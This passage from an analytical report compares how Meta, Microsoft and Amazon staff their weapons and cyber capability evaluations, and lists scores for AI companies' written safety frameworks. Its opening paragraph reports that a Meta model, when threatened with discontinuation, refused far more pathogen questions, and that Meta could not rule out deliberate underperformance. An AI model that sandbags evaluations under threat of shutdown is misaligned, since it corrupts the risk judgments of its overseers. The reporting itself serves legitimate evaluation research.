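Meta also tested whether Contemplating would hide its abilities. When testers threatened to discontinue the model, it refused 56% of the questions about human pathogens, up from 2%. Its written reasoning suggested that it had taken the threat for a jailbreak. Meta admits that it couldn't fully distinguish safety refusals from deliberate underperformance because it had tested only the finished product. It had tested a helpful-only version of Muse Spark to avoid this problem.

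Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk oversaw the evaluation process and were the key decision-makers for the risk ratings. Legal, policy, risk and compliance staff reviewed the work.

In October, Meta introduced two Muse Wonder models with a model card. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* that the company again could not rule out that, without safeguards, the models posed a high risk in chemistry and biology, and rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower. Meta said a full report with more safety evaluations would follow soon.

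### Retraining, hiring and contracting

| Company | Weapons tests | Cyber tests | What the documents leave unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Outside firms and government institutes supply much of the expertise | Its AI Red Team, with an unnamed outside assessor | How much retraining the red team needed |
| Amazon | Nemesys Insights ran the expert grading and the uplift study | In-house security teams for Nova Premier | Whether these staff also red-team products |
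| Meta | A new internal group, with Deloitte, Faculty, Frontier Design and SecureBio | The same group and the AI Security Team, with some challenges from Irregular | How many of Meta's older red-teamers joined the group |

None of the three companies describes retraining product testers to evaluate weapons-related capabilities. Amazon comes closest to showing a team that learned on the job. Its responsible-AI group signed both Nova reports, and five of the first report's seven authors also worked on the second. The second report has better cyber tests and a far larger study with human participants, though Nemesys may deserve much of the credit for that study.

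The reports' reference lists show that Meta hired people who had worked on earlier evaluations. Nathaniel Li, who led the June report, co-wrote both the Virology Capabilities Test and a widely used benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Summer Yue, a senior contributor, also worked on the hazardous-knowledge benchmark. Cristina Menghini, who led the work on loss of control, helped write a test of whether models lie under pressure. Amazon used the virology and hazardous-knowledge tests on Nova 2.0 Lite, so it relied on work by people now at Meta.

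Meta still needed contractors for biology. Three of its four, Deloitte, Faculty and SecureBio, had also worked for Anthropic, so buying this expertise is normal even among companies that specialise in capability evaluation. It probably makes sense, because a few biosecurity firms can learn from several developers' models, while a company might need its own specialists for only a few weeks before each release.

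A company also needs someone on staff who can question its contractors' work. When Meta's experts disagreed about critical failures, somebody had to choose a scoring rule and understand what it left out. Amazon calls Nemesys an independent auditor, but Nemesys ran the weapons studies itself, so Amazon's own staff had to check its methods. METR had a clearer auditing role because it reviewed work Amazon had done.

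### Scores for written commitments

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Six of the companies scored as follows:

| Score | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Amazon |
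|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 21% | 20% | 18% | 18% |
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 23% | 22% | 7% | 11% |
| Analysing risks | 21% | 28% | 27% | 21% | 13% | 16% |
| Reducing risks | 41% | 38% | 20% | 27% | 28% | 23% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 15% | 12% | 25% | 21% |

The scores measure what companies promise in writing, not how well they test. Amazon's study of nearly 800 people therefore doesn't raise its score, and Microsoft's score doesn't drop because it released MAI-Thinking-1 without a capability evaluation. A company could also score well for having a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model. Stelling and colleagues point out both limits, and add that a company's practice may be better or worse than its promises.

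Anthropic and OpenAI are clearly ahead, but the scoring involves judgement, so the gaps among the other four are too small to mean much. Google DeepMind and Meta scored nearly the same here, while AI Lab Watch, which also considers companies' research and model reports, gave them 20% and 5%. Stelling and colleagues graded an Anthropic policy that is now out of date and a Meta framework that the company replaced in April 2026. Microsoft's 7% for identifying risks probably reflects the first version of its framework, which barely mentioned risk modelling.

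None of the twelve companies scored above 10% for committing to look for kinds of risk that nobody has yet listed, or for promising to use red-teaming results in its risk models. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider the discovery of new kinds of harm one of the main advantages of red-teaming over benchmarks, but the companies' frameworks make almost no formal use of this advantage, even at companies that employ experienced red teams.
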